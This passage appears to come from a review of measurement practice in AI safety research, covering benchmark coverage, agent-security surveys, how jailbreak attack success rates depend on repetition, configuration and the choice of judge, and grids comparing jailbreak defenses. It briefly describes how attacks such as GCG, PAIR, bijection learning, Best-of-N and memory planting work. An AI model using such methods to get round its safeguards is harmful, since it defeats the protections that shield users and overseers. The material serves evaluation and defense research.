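| What the benchmark can find | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks that its makers defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of a failure that its makers expected | 33 (16%) |
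| Problems well known in machine learning but seldom treated as safety issues | 5 (2%) |
| Behavior that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) |

They also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues treat the 81% as a weakness, and it is one for discovering new dangers. Fixed tests of known risks also make safety methods easier to compare, because two teams can run the same test, whereas a benchmark that searches for new failures may find different ones in each system. But developers can tune a defense to a static attack, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. The count therefore suggests that the field is better equipped for average-case comparisons than for worst-case ones.

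### Surveys of agent security

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells. The rows and columns are seven layers of an agent system, such as its memory and its tools, and four time scales, from attacks that work within a single response to attacks that build up over many sessions. Only 18 of the papers are about defenses. Seven cells contain no defenses, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven.

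Some of these cells are blank because the grid is so fine. Each paper in the survey covers 1.24 cells on average. At that rate, 18 defense papers could fill at most 22 of the 28 cells, even if none overlapped. The three cells with attacks but no defenses are stronger evidence of neglect than the four with neither.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that ran at least one attack on an agent and released code, prompts, data or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which are associated with studies already in the review. They list incompatible metrics and limited testing of defenses against adaptive attacks among the main obstacles to comparison. They stress that their findings describe the selected studies, not the whole field. Teams that release their materials may well test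 more carefully than others, in which case the field as a whole would look worse.

The totals of 18 defense papers and 22 attack studies are counts of publications, and one publication may contain a single experiment or dozens. They don't show how many attacks each defense was tested against or which earlier defenses it was compared with.

### Independent checks of alignment claims

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at whether anyone outside the original team had checked a paper's main claim. The pilot study covered ten papers on alignment, the work of keeping AI systems' goals and behavior compatible with human values. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models, and one about robustness. None of the ten cites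 an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim.

The 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie argues that an upper limit this low shows that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That claim is a little strong for ten papers, because if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded every paper alone, and the interval doesn't allow for misreadings or for borderline cases that another person would have judged differently. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

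The measure is also demanding for new work, because other teams usually try to replicate a result only after it appears, so the original paper can seldom cite them. It could, however, cite an audit or red-team exercise that its authors arranged before publication. The zero is therefore evidence that authors publish before outsiders have checked their claims, but it does not measure how often outsiders check them later. Nasr and colleagues did such a later check when they broke twelve published defenses, and their work would not have raised the score of any of the original papers.

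Four of the ten papers in the pilot report worst-case or adversarial results. Three are on red-teaming or safety evaluation and one is on robustness, so such tests are their subject. None of the other six papers reports any. Ten papers are too few to establish why, but a subfield's habits may influence which tests its authors report as much as any individual decision does.

### Comparisons between defenses

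None of these figures for AI safety shows how many earlier defenses each new defense paper compares itself with, which Blalock and colleagues counted for pruning. Reviews of benchmarks do not fill that gap, because they do not examine how papers use the benchmarks. HarmBench covers four cells of the attack matrix, but a team that runs only its version of GCG has tested one. Beyer and colleagues found that authors also trim standard datasets. Other teams go beyond any benchmark by writing an adaptive attack for their own defense. The contents of benchmarks therefore do not show either the most or the least that papers test.

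An auditor could follow the pruning study's method by collecting papers that propose defenses, then adding every defense they compare against until no new ones appear. For each paper, the auditor would record the rival defenses, attacks, target models, requests, judges and response budgets. The auditor could then calculate the share of papers that compare against no rival and the share that compare against one, and list the defenses that no later paper has tested.

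The hard part would be deciding when two tests match. In pruning, dataset and architecture alone produced 195 combinations. In safety research, ten attacks, ten target models and four judges already make 400, without counting differences in requests or budget. A strict matching rule would leave almost every cell blank, while a loose one would treat results as comparable when they are not, for example when two teams used different judges. An auditor would do best to publish the count under several rules.

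### Errors from extraction and coding

Reading hundreds of papers takes a long time, so reviewers now give much of the work to language models. In the attack study, a model assigned about 95% of the attacks to their types. Humans checked 200 of these assignments and found 92% correct, and only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. Agreement on the exact cell of the matrix was lower. Two human annotators agreed on 86% of 115 attacks, and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the original assignment on 80.5% of 200. Because the humans also disagreed with each other, much of the uncertainty probably comes from the categories and would remain if humans did all the reading.

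Missed attacks are more worrying than misplaced ones. In a spot check, the model listed 76 of the 85 attacks it should have and tended to miss lesser-known ones, which makes neglected areas look emptier than they are. Iyer and colleagues also checked the corpus against an independent survey and found that it contained only eight of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, although other papers in the corpus mention the techniques from the missing 18. The finding about benchmarks is more reliable because the researchers read each benchmark's documentation themselves.

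A language model can also check a person's work, but its agreement is weak evidence if it has already seen the person's answer. In the agent-benchmark review, the first author assigned the risk categories, and three language models then looked for mistakes. They suggested no change to 99.1% of 450 entries. Li and colleagues warn that this figure likely overstates reliability, because the models may have been biased toward the existing answers. Having two people read each paper independently, as in the software security audit, is a better test. Those readers initially disagreed about something in eight of the 50 papers, and in two of the eight, discussion added a fault that one of them had missed.

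Chu, who also worked alone, does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. That margin is reasonable for a cell with 20 papers, but a cell counted as empty would no longer be a gap if another coder placed a single paper there.

### Effects of the choice of categories

Reviewers also decide what counts as a benchmark, an attack or a risk, and they can reach opposite conclusions about the same papers. Chu reports that no benchmark in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions. Li and colleagues list seven benchmarks that mainly concern memory and stored state. One of the seven is MINJA, a method for planting false memories in an agent through ordinary queries, which Chu's survey includes as an attack. The two reviews give very different impressions of how well researchers have covered memory attacks.

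The attack matrix has a similar inconsistency. Its cell for stealing information through indirect injection lists no attack types, and Iyer and colleagues describe that combination as absent from the papers, yet they also record that InjecAgent and AgentDojo test it. This happened because they used two reasonable but different methods, classifying published attacks by type and placing the two benchmarks directly by mechanism and goal.

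The exact percentages are less reliable than findings that don't depend on how the categories are defined. For example, merging or splitting columns in the matrix would change the 25% figure, but the matrix would still include no test for attacks that disrupt a service.

### From a gap to a wrong conclusion

Even a perfect count would not show whether a missing test had changed anyone's conclusion. A method may be the best available even if its paper compares it with no others, and a comparison with ten other methods may still omit the only one that matters. Someone has to run the missing tests and comparisons to find out.

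Readers can sometimes calculate how much a fault changed a paper's results from the published numbers, but not when the fault is a test that nobody ran or reported. The software security audit found 12 papers that had averaged their slowdowns with the wrong kind of mean. For eight papers that should have used the geometric mean, van der Kouwe and colleagues could recalculate the result from the published tables or graphs. In four of the eight, the difference was below 1%. In the other four, the error made the paper's own defense look slower than it was, in one case by more than a factor of two. The error therefore gave none of the eight papers a meaningful advantage.

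New experiments can show whether the choice of test matters. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks they reviewed, and Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. The pruning experiments compared removing the least important parameters across the whole network with removing a fixed share from each layer. On one network, whole-network pruning gave better accuracy for a given model size, while layer-by-layer pruning gave better accuracy for a given reduction in computation. Papers often report only one of these two measures, so an author could have named either approach the winner without any error in the data. Someone would have to rerun the methods in the 81 papers to learn how many named the wrong winner.

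## Experiments that change how attack success is counted

Two papers can report very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same attack on the same model because they count success differently. Several groups have measured the size of this effect by changing the number of responses an attack may sample, the attack's settings or the judge, then checking whether the ASR or the ranking of methods changes. Some experiments change more than one of these at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

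### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate how future patients would do. If the 65% measured survival over two years and the 40% over three, the comparison would be unfair, and enrolling more patients would not fix it.

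An ASR is also an estimate, and the quantity it estimates depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals matter, and what actions and resources the attacker is allowed. A team has to specify all of these. It then uses a judge to approximate the success criterion and a list of requests to approximate the range of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison, *conceptual coherence* (the ASRs estimate comparable quantities) and *measurement validity* (each ASR measures its own quantity accurately).

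Papers can easily violate conceptual coherence by using one name for different quantities. In the paper that introduced JailbreakRadar, Junjie Chu and colleagues compare attacks and use "Top-1" ASR for roughly the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves. The paper on the GPTFuzzer attack uses the same term for the ASR of the single best variant. On the same data, the JailbreakRadar figure can never be lower than the GPTFuzzer figure and will often be much higher.

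An attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading if some of the test requests aren't actually prohibited. Junjie Chu and colleagues based the 160 requests in JailbreakRadar on AI companies' usage policies, and they reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would arguably break it, and answering the other two would be allowed. Many of the ten only ask whether the model is able to do something. Part of the reported ASR may therefore come from answers that OpenAI allowed.

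### Repeated attempts

The repeated-attempts formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, gives the chance that at least one of *K* independent responses succeeds, where *p* is the chance that a single response succeeds. All *K* responses fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. If an attack succeeds on 1% of single responses (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is about 98%.

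Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They reported an attack success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. For GCG, they tuned a string for 500 steps and then drew one response. If every request were equally hard, a 0.56% chance of success per response would be enough to produce the 89%.

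This does not show that GCG is the better attack, because counting only one response understates the attacker's effort when tuning GCG takes a great deal of computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, which counts GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps works.

They also tested the effect of repetition separately from the effect of the settings. Using two sizes of Llama 2 and the 100 requests from the original study, they drew 49 responses per request at each of the 49 settings. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had concluded that certain settings make models more vulnerable. The new results suggest that settings that make responses more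 random help mainly when the attacker also gets many tries.

An invented example shows how the ASR can stay the same with one response per request but rise with repeated responses. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. Its ASR is 20% whether each request gets one response or 49. If each response instead has a 20% chance of success on every request, the ASR is still 20% with one response but almost 100% with 49. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 partway from the first pattern toward the second. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to a small chance per response, which becomes much larger over 49 responses.

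### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone is so effective, an attack that gets many tries per request should have to beat repeating the unmodified request. Junjie Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified requests had an ASR of 31%, the best jailbreak had 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each without a jailbreak, the ASR was 83%.

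The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect them to agree in most cases. The repetition test also used a very high temperature of 2.0, so it differed from the original baseline in both repetition and temperature. An attacker needs control of the temperature to do the same, and very random text may be harder to judge. Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which makes a high score easier to reach. Still, an ASR of 60% is weak evidence that a jailbreak is effective when repetition may do better.

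Nguyen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests and a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response to each unmodified request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, 50% succeeded under a language model that follows StrongReject's instructions, 80% under a trained classifier and 100% under a keyword rule. Only the number of responses changed, so repetition must account for the rise under each judge. Some of the responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. One of the researchers read through the responses and informally estimated the true success rate at about 42%.

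### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. One wraps the request in layers of fiction, and the other has the model reword the request over several rounds. The fiction attack originally drew one response per request, which they raised to five. The rewording attack originally ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, which they cut to one such search.

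| Attack | Original setup | Revised setup |
|---|---|---|
| Layered fiction | 32% | 66% |
| Rewording | 64% | 16% |

The rewording attack led by 32 points in the original setup and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revision changed only the number of responses for the fiction attack, but it also changed the structure of the search for the rewording attack, because a single search has one starting point instead of five and each rewording builds on the last. The experiment therefore shows that a defensible change of setup can reverse a ranking, but not how much of the reversal comes from the budget. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

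The fiction attack also shows a limit of the repeated-attempts formula. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each try, five tries should give an ASR of about 85%, well above the 66% observed. The likely reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Extra tries add little for requests on which the attack already succeeds or almost never succeeds, so applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the gain from repetition.

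### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings that a researcher must choose, and papers often report only the best combination. To test what such reports omit, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with three instruction templates at three search depths, and bijection learning in 36 configurations. Bijection learning teaches the model a code for replacing letters and then sends the request in that code. For each attack, they compared the success rate of the best single configuration with the union, the share of 100 requests for which at least one configuration succeeded.

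| Attack and model | Mean configuration | Best configuration | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The attack success rate of the best single configuration is 18 to 33 points lower than that of the union of configurations. Maple and colleagues recommend that papers report both rates, as well as the gap between the best and mean rates as a fraction of the best.

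They also answer the objection that the best-case ASR is already the right number because it shows what an attacker can do. The best single configuration understates the worst case for the same reason the best single attack does, which is a good reason to report the union across configurations. The mean is less useful because it depends on which configurations the researchers chose to include. Anyone can lower it by adding settings that no attacker would use, and two thirds of the bijection settings never worked on Llama 3.1 8B.

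The union covers 36 configurations, so it also draws 36 responses. Maple and colleagues did not run the best configuration 36 times for comparison, so some of the gap may come from repetition. Their results for bijection learning make this a serious possibility. They define one of the two settings they varied as the number of letters the code leaves unchanged, and the best configuration on all three models set it to 26. By that definition, the code changed nothing, and the model received the request in plain text after some worked examples. Together, six versions of this near-plain request reached 95 of the 100 goals on Mistral.

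PAIR's three templates may succeed on different requests, but the gap doesn't prove that they do. At the greatest depth on Mistral, their ASRs were 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes were independent, the templates would together succeed on about 93% of requests, more than the 88% observed.

### Changing the judge

Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests to test eight attacks on three models. One of these was the translation attack that scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another. They judged responses with the keyword rule, the language model Qwen3 with StrongReject's instructions, and a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The table gives average ASRs across the three models, calculated from their results.

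| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

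The three strongest attacks under the keyword rule rank eighth, sixth and fifth under the Qwen3 judge. Translation does worse than no attack under that judge, so a defense tested only against translation could get credit for stopping an attack that barely worked. The judges also differ in more than strictness. The classifier rejected every response to the fiction attack, while the Qwen3 judge accepted more than a third of them.

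This experiment comes close to isolating the judge's effect, but some attacks produced several responses per request, and the three scoring procedures differed in how they selected among them. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under the Qwen3 judge, so that judge is not fully independent of the attacks. Nobody has checked its accuracy against human labels on these responses.

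Beyer and colleagues isolated the judge's effect more rigorously by having two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small StrongReject model, score the same 5.27 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongReject was stricter overall. Lowering every ASR equally would do little harm, but the gap between the two judges varied widely, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

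Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the ASR was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Disagreement between two judges shows that they apply different definitions or that at least one makes mistakes. A simple formula shows what mistakes do to an ASR. Let *a* be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really meet the criterion for success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all responses and contribute TPR·*a* to the measured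 rate. Real failures make up the other 1 − *a* and contribute FPR·(1 − *a*). With one response per request,

$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can look different. In their example, the true success rate is 50% on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Those figures imply the following error rates:

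| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge makes equally many mistakes on both systems, but on A it mostly misses successful attacks, while on B it mostly counts failed attacks as successes. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy. A team that measures both error rates separately for each system can recover the true success rate by rearranging the formula as *a* = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreak studies rarely report judge performance for each target model.

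Beyer and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a paper by Guan and colleagues that compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Under an automated judge, the ASR was about 12% for o1 and 21% for Claude, as Beyer and colleagues read the rates from a chart. That difference was significant (p = 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 8% and 10%, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The automated judge had overstated the ASR by about 4 percentage points for o1 and 11 for Claude. Beyer and colleagues add that the paper's overall finding holds up because Guan and colleagues also ran larger internal tests.

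Judge errors matter more when an attack draws many responses. If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of failed responses, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would credit an attack that never works with success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge will seldom mistake an outright refusal for a success, however often the model repeats it. Even so, a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may be much too inaccurate for attacks that make many attempts.

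### How accurate judges are

Measured judge accuracy ranges from excellent to useless. Mu compared six judges on two collections of human-labeled responses, using the same language model for the five judges that need one, so that differences among those five reflect the judging procedure rather than the model. JADES was the most accurate on both collections and matched 95.2% of the human labels on the second. Its false positive rates on the two collections were 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject came second on both. The HarmBench classifier, which uses its own model, scored 88.3% on the first collection.

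A judge can have high accuracy even when many of the successes it reports are false. In the second collection, humans had labeled only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right about 85.5% of the 330 responses, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers collected responses from four models under five attacks, including plain requests with no jailbreak, and had people label 6,642 of them. They then tested four judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' scores were close to 50%. For plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time.

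The same classifier therefore scored 88.3% in one study and close to chance in the other. The main reason is probably how the researchers chose the responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled only responses that a StrongReject model had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and left responses that were either harmful or had fooled one judge. The near-chance result is therefore weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy over everything a model writes. The absence of refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mu's second collection also excluded them and JADES did very well on it. The studies also used different attacks, models and labeling rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer that tried to help as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

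An attack success rate (ASR) counts the responses that a judge flags as harmful, so wrongly flagged responses inflate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that humans also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. Because the responses stay the same and only the judging changes, the reversal is good evidence that judge errors can decide which attack looks best.

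The size of the correction is less certain. The correction removes false successes but can't restore real ones that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the unflagged responses. It also treats a goal with many flagged responses like a goal with one. If 30% of flagged responses are harmful and errors are independent, a goal with five flagged responses has an 83% chance of at least one real success, so the researchers recommend collecting several per goal. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless labels but reverses their percentages, so it is unclear whether StrongReject was wrong about 22% or 78% of the responses it flagged. A remark that the lowest harm ratings were the most common suggests 78%.

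Taking a vote among judges does not solve the problem. For several of the harmful requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best raised average accuracy to 70%. A benchmark made from those requests would give more reliable scores, but it would leave out the kinds of harm that are hard to recognize.

### Defenses that trigger the judge

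A defense can also change how a judge scores a response without changing what the model will do. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found this in their own earlier experiments, which tested simplified versions of three published defenses on eight models that read both images and text. Two of the defenses add safety instructions to the prompt, and one of those tells the model to reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers. The experiments used a keyword rule that counted any response containing words such as "harmful" or "unethical" as a refusal, so a response that said a request was not harmful and then answered it was scored as a refusal.

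The keyword rule flagged 7,532 of 28,000 responses to harmless requests, which would be an over-refusal rate of 27%. A language model that read the responses found an estimated 138 refusals, or 0.52% of the usable responses. Of the flagged responses that the language model classed as answers, 90% came from setups that used the reasoning instructions, and nearly all of those repeated wording from the instructions. When the language model judged the same responses twice, its judgments often differed on which few were refusals. But it would have had to miss nearly all the real refusals to explain the 55-fold gap between the two counts.

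This error makes a defense look worse than it is on harmless requests and better than it is on harmful ones. If a model gives dangerous instructions and remarks that they are harmful, the keyword rule records a refusal, so the defense lowers the judge's TPR in the judge-error formula. In the earlier experiments, combining the two kinds of safety instructions had raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 pairings of a model with a set of harmful requests. Nutfullin and colleagues no longer treat this as evidence of safety, because the keyword rule can't distinguish a real improvement from a model echoing its safety instructions. Under such a rule, a comparison between a defended model and an undefended one reflects changes in both the model's behavior and the judge's error rate.

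The keyword rule also counted an empty response as safe. Three of the models had returned empty responses to harmless requests in one prompt format, and the tests on harmful requests used that same format. The surviving summaries don't record how many of those responses were empty, so nobody can tell how much of the three models' safety score came from a technical fault.

### Sampling noise and implementation details

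Two teams using the same judge and budget can still get different results by chance. With 50 requests per system and success rates near one half, two ASRs must differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable at the 5% level. With 150 requests, the threshold is about 11 points. These figures assume that each system faces its own random sample of requests, and comparing systems on the same requests can lower the threshold. Beyer and colleagues found that some published work used samples of only 40 or 50 requests, which are therefore large enough to detect a large difference but not a modest one.

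Beyer and colleagues got the ASR range of 71% to 85% for GCG by changing single details of a reference version, which reached 77% against Llama 3.1 8B. The 85% came from a different standard template for formatting the conversation, and the 71% from storing the model's parameters at lower precision. Leaving out the developer's recommended system message reduced the ASR much further, to 47%.

Another experiment tested the effect of a whitespace symbol that begins every Llama 2 response but does not appear in the displayed text. A GCG implementation that accounted for the symbol reached an ASR of 91% after 250 steps, while one that omitted it reached 63%. The mistake produces no error message. If a team made it while testing a defense, the defense would appear to have stopped attacks that failed because of the bug.

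### The case for imperfect measurements

Beyer and colleagues also set out the opposing view. Small datasets let researchers with modest budgets test more ideas, and 50 requests are enough to show a large effect. In one study, 100 carefully selected questions were enough to estimate scores on all of MMLU, which has more than 15,000. Automated judges are imperfect, but researchers keep improving them, and people can't read millions of responses. Machine learning has also advanced quickly in areas with flawed metrics, such as image generation, and improvements developed on one image dataset have often carried over to others.

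These arguments are convincing for some purposes. An attack that raises a model's ASR from near zero to near 100% on 50 requests has broken the model, and sampling noise could not plausibly explain the increase. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt tests that only look for examples of bad behavior and don't compare rates. The arguments are weaker for ranking defenses. A team would need more than 400 requests per defense to distinguish reliably between ASRs of 5% and 10%, and a larger sample would not correct for a judge that makes different mistakes on different defenses. The evidence from image datasets also concerns average performance on ordinary data, where nobody is searching for inputs that exploit weaknesses in the model or the judge.

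## Defenses and models run on the same tests

A single team can fix a patchy comparison grid by running every method on every test. Several teams have done much of this for jailbreak defenses, guard models (classifiers that screen text going into or out of a chatbot) and AI agents. Their comparisons are fairer, but the winner still often changes with the attack or how the team averages its results.

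### 29 defenses against 19 attacks

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 29 defenses against each of 19 attacks, using 342 harmful requests from 12 risk categories. Every defended run used the same small model, Vicuna 7B. The team also attacked 13 other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5, but without any defense.

The table gives ASRs for six of the defenses. The last two columns cover all 19 attacks and are calculated from the published results.

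| Defense | Morpheus | PAIR | LAA | DRA | GCG | Past tense | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% | 72% | 78% | 58% | 54% | 51% | 78% |
| RA-LLM | 5% | 3% | 52% | 6% | 2% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| In-context defense | 5% | 34% | 23% | 1% | 2% | 53% | 15% | 53% |
| Backdoor Alignment | 41% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 22% | 43% | 16% | 43% |
| Prompt Guard | 50% | 1% | 69% | 24% | 2% | 40% | 22% | 69% |
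| C-advipo | 1% | 26% | 36% | 55% | 26% | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 55% | 53% | 63% | 20% | 3% | 36% | 27% | 63% |

No defense has the lowest ASR on every attack. On 14 of the 19 attacks, a single defense has the lowest ASR, but which defense that is varies, with seven different ones coming first at least once. The best defense overall depends on how the results are summarized. RA-LLM, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks whether the model still accepts it, has the lowest mean ASR. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, comes first or joint first on six attacks, more than any other defense. Backdoor Alignment, which trains the model to behave safely when it sees a secret trigger, has the lowest worst-case ASR, at 43%. Every defense therefore has an ASR of at least 43% on some attack, so none of the 29 could support a claim to stop jailbreaks in general.

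Some of the reversals are extreme. C-advipo, which trains a model on artificial attacks, is the best of the 29 against Morpheus, an attack that plans over several rounds of conversation. It is the worst of the 29 against DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reassemble it. The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, so it nearly eliminates GCG's gibberish but does little against Morpheus's fluent prose. (The paper's discussion gives 33% for that pair, but its table gives 55%.)

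Of the 29 defenses in this grid, 22 come first or joint first on at least one attack, so a team could promote any of those 22 by choosing which attacks to report. Even Layer-AdvPatcher, which has the highest mean ASR at 38%, ties for first with 11 others against an attack that reaches only 11% of goals with no defense. But RA-LLM beats Layer-AdvPatcher on 15 of the 19 attacks, so a random choice of tests would usually rank those two correctly. It would be much less reliable for the defenses near the top, whose means differ by only a few points.

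The undefended rates are averages across 19 judges, whose results on PAIR ranged from 2% to 98%. Comparing the defended rows with each other is probably more reliable than comparing them with the first row.

### 15 defenses and their effect on usefulness

Luo and Han's study covers 15 defenses, 19 attacks and nine target models, which allows 2,565 combinations, but it reports only 120 results for single defenses. The team first dropped four defenses that reduced models' usefulness more than the others did. It then tested the remaining 11 against five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, running the guard model WildGuard once on inputs and once on outputs.

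Luo and Han say that running every attack against every defense would take too many resources, and that choosing attacks with particular defenses in mind could look like cherry-picking. They therefore chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss an attack that beats a particular defense.

The table gives ASRs on Vicuna for some of the single defenses. The last column gives the average change in usefulness, as judged against a reference model.

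| Defense | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% | |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on inputs | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 on outputs | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% | 39% | −4.1% |
| Self-reminder | 100% | 59% | 82% | 96% | 92% | −6.7% |
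| In-context defense | 100% | 68% | 98% | 99% | 97% | −1.5% |

The perplexity filter stops DSN, which appends an optimized string to the request, but has no effect on Adaptive, which despite its name is a fixed template and suffix in this study. Prompt Guard 2 does the reverse. WildGuard on inputs comes closest to leading across all five attacks and both models, with an average ASR reduction of 80%. But ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it in a scenario, still reaches 60% of goals on Vicuna against it. Neither this team nor Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attack for each defense, so all of these rates may understate what a determined attacker could do.

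Running WildGuard on inputs also reduces usefulness more than most of the other single defenses do, so the safest choice is not the least disruptive one. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the team measured attack resistance on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but usefulness on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

A later experiment in the same paper measured everything on the same model. Luo and Han put three combinations of defenses on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and attacked them with 200 new goals. They also counted refusals of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark. These are the results for two of the combinations on GPT-5.4-mini:

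| Combination | Highest ASR | Average ASR reduction | Usefulness | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards on inputs, two on outputs | 1.0% | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Two guards on inputs | 21.5% | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

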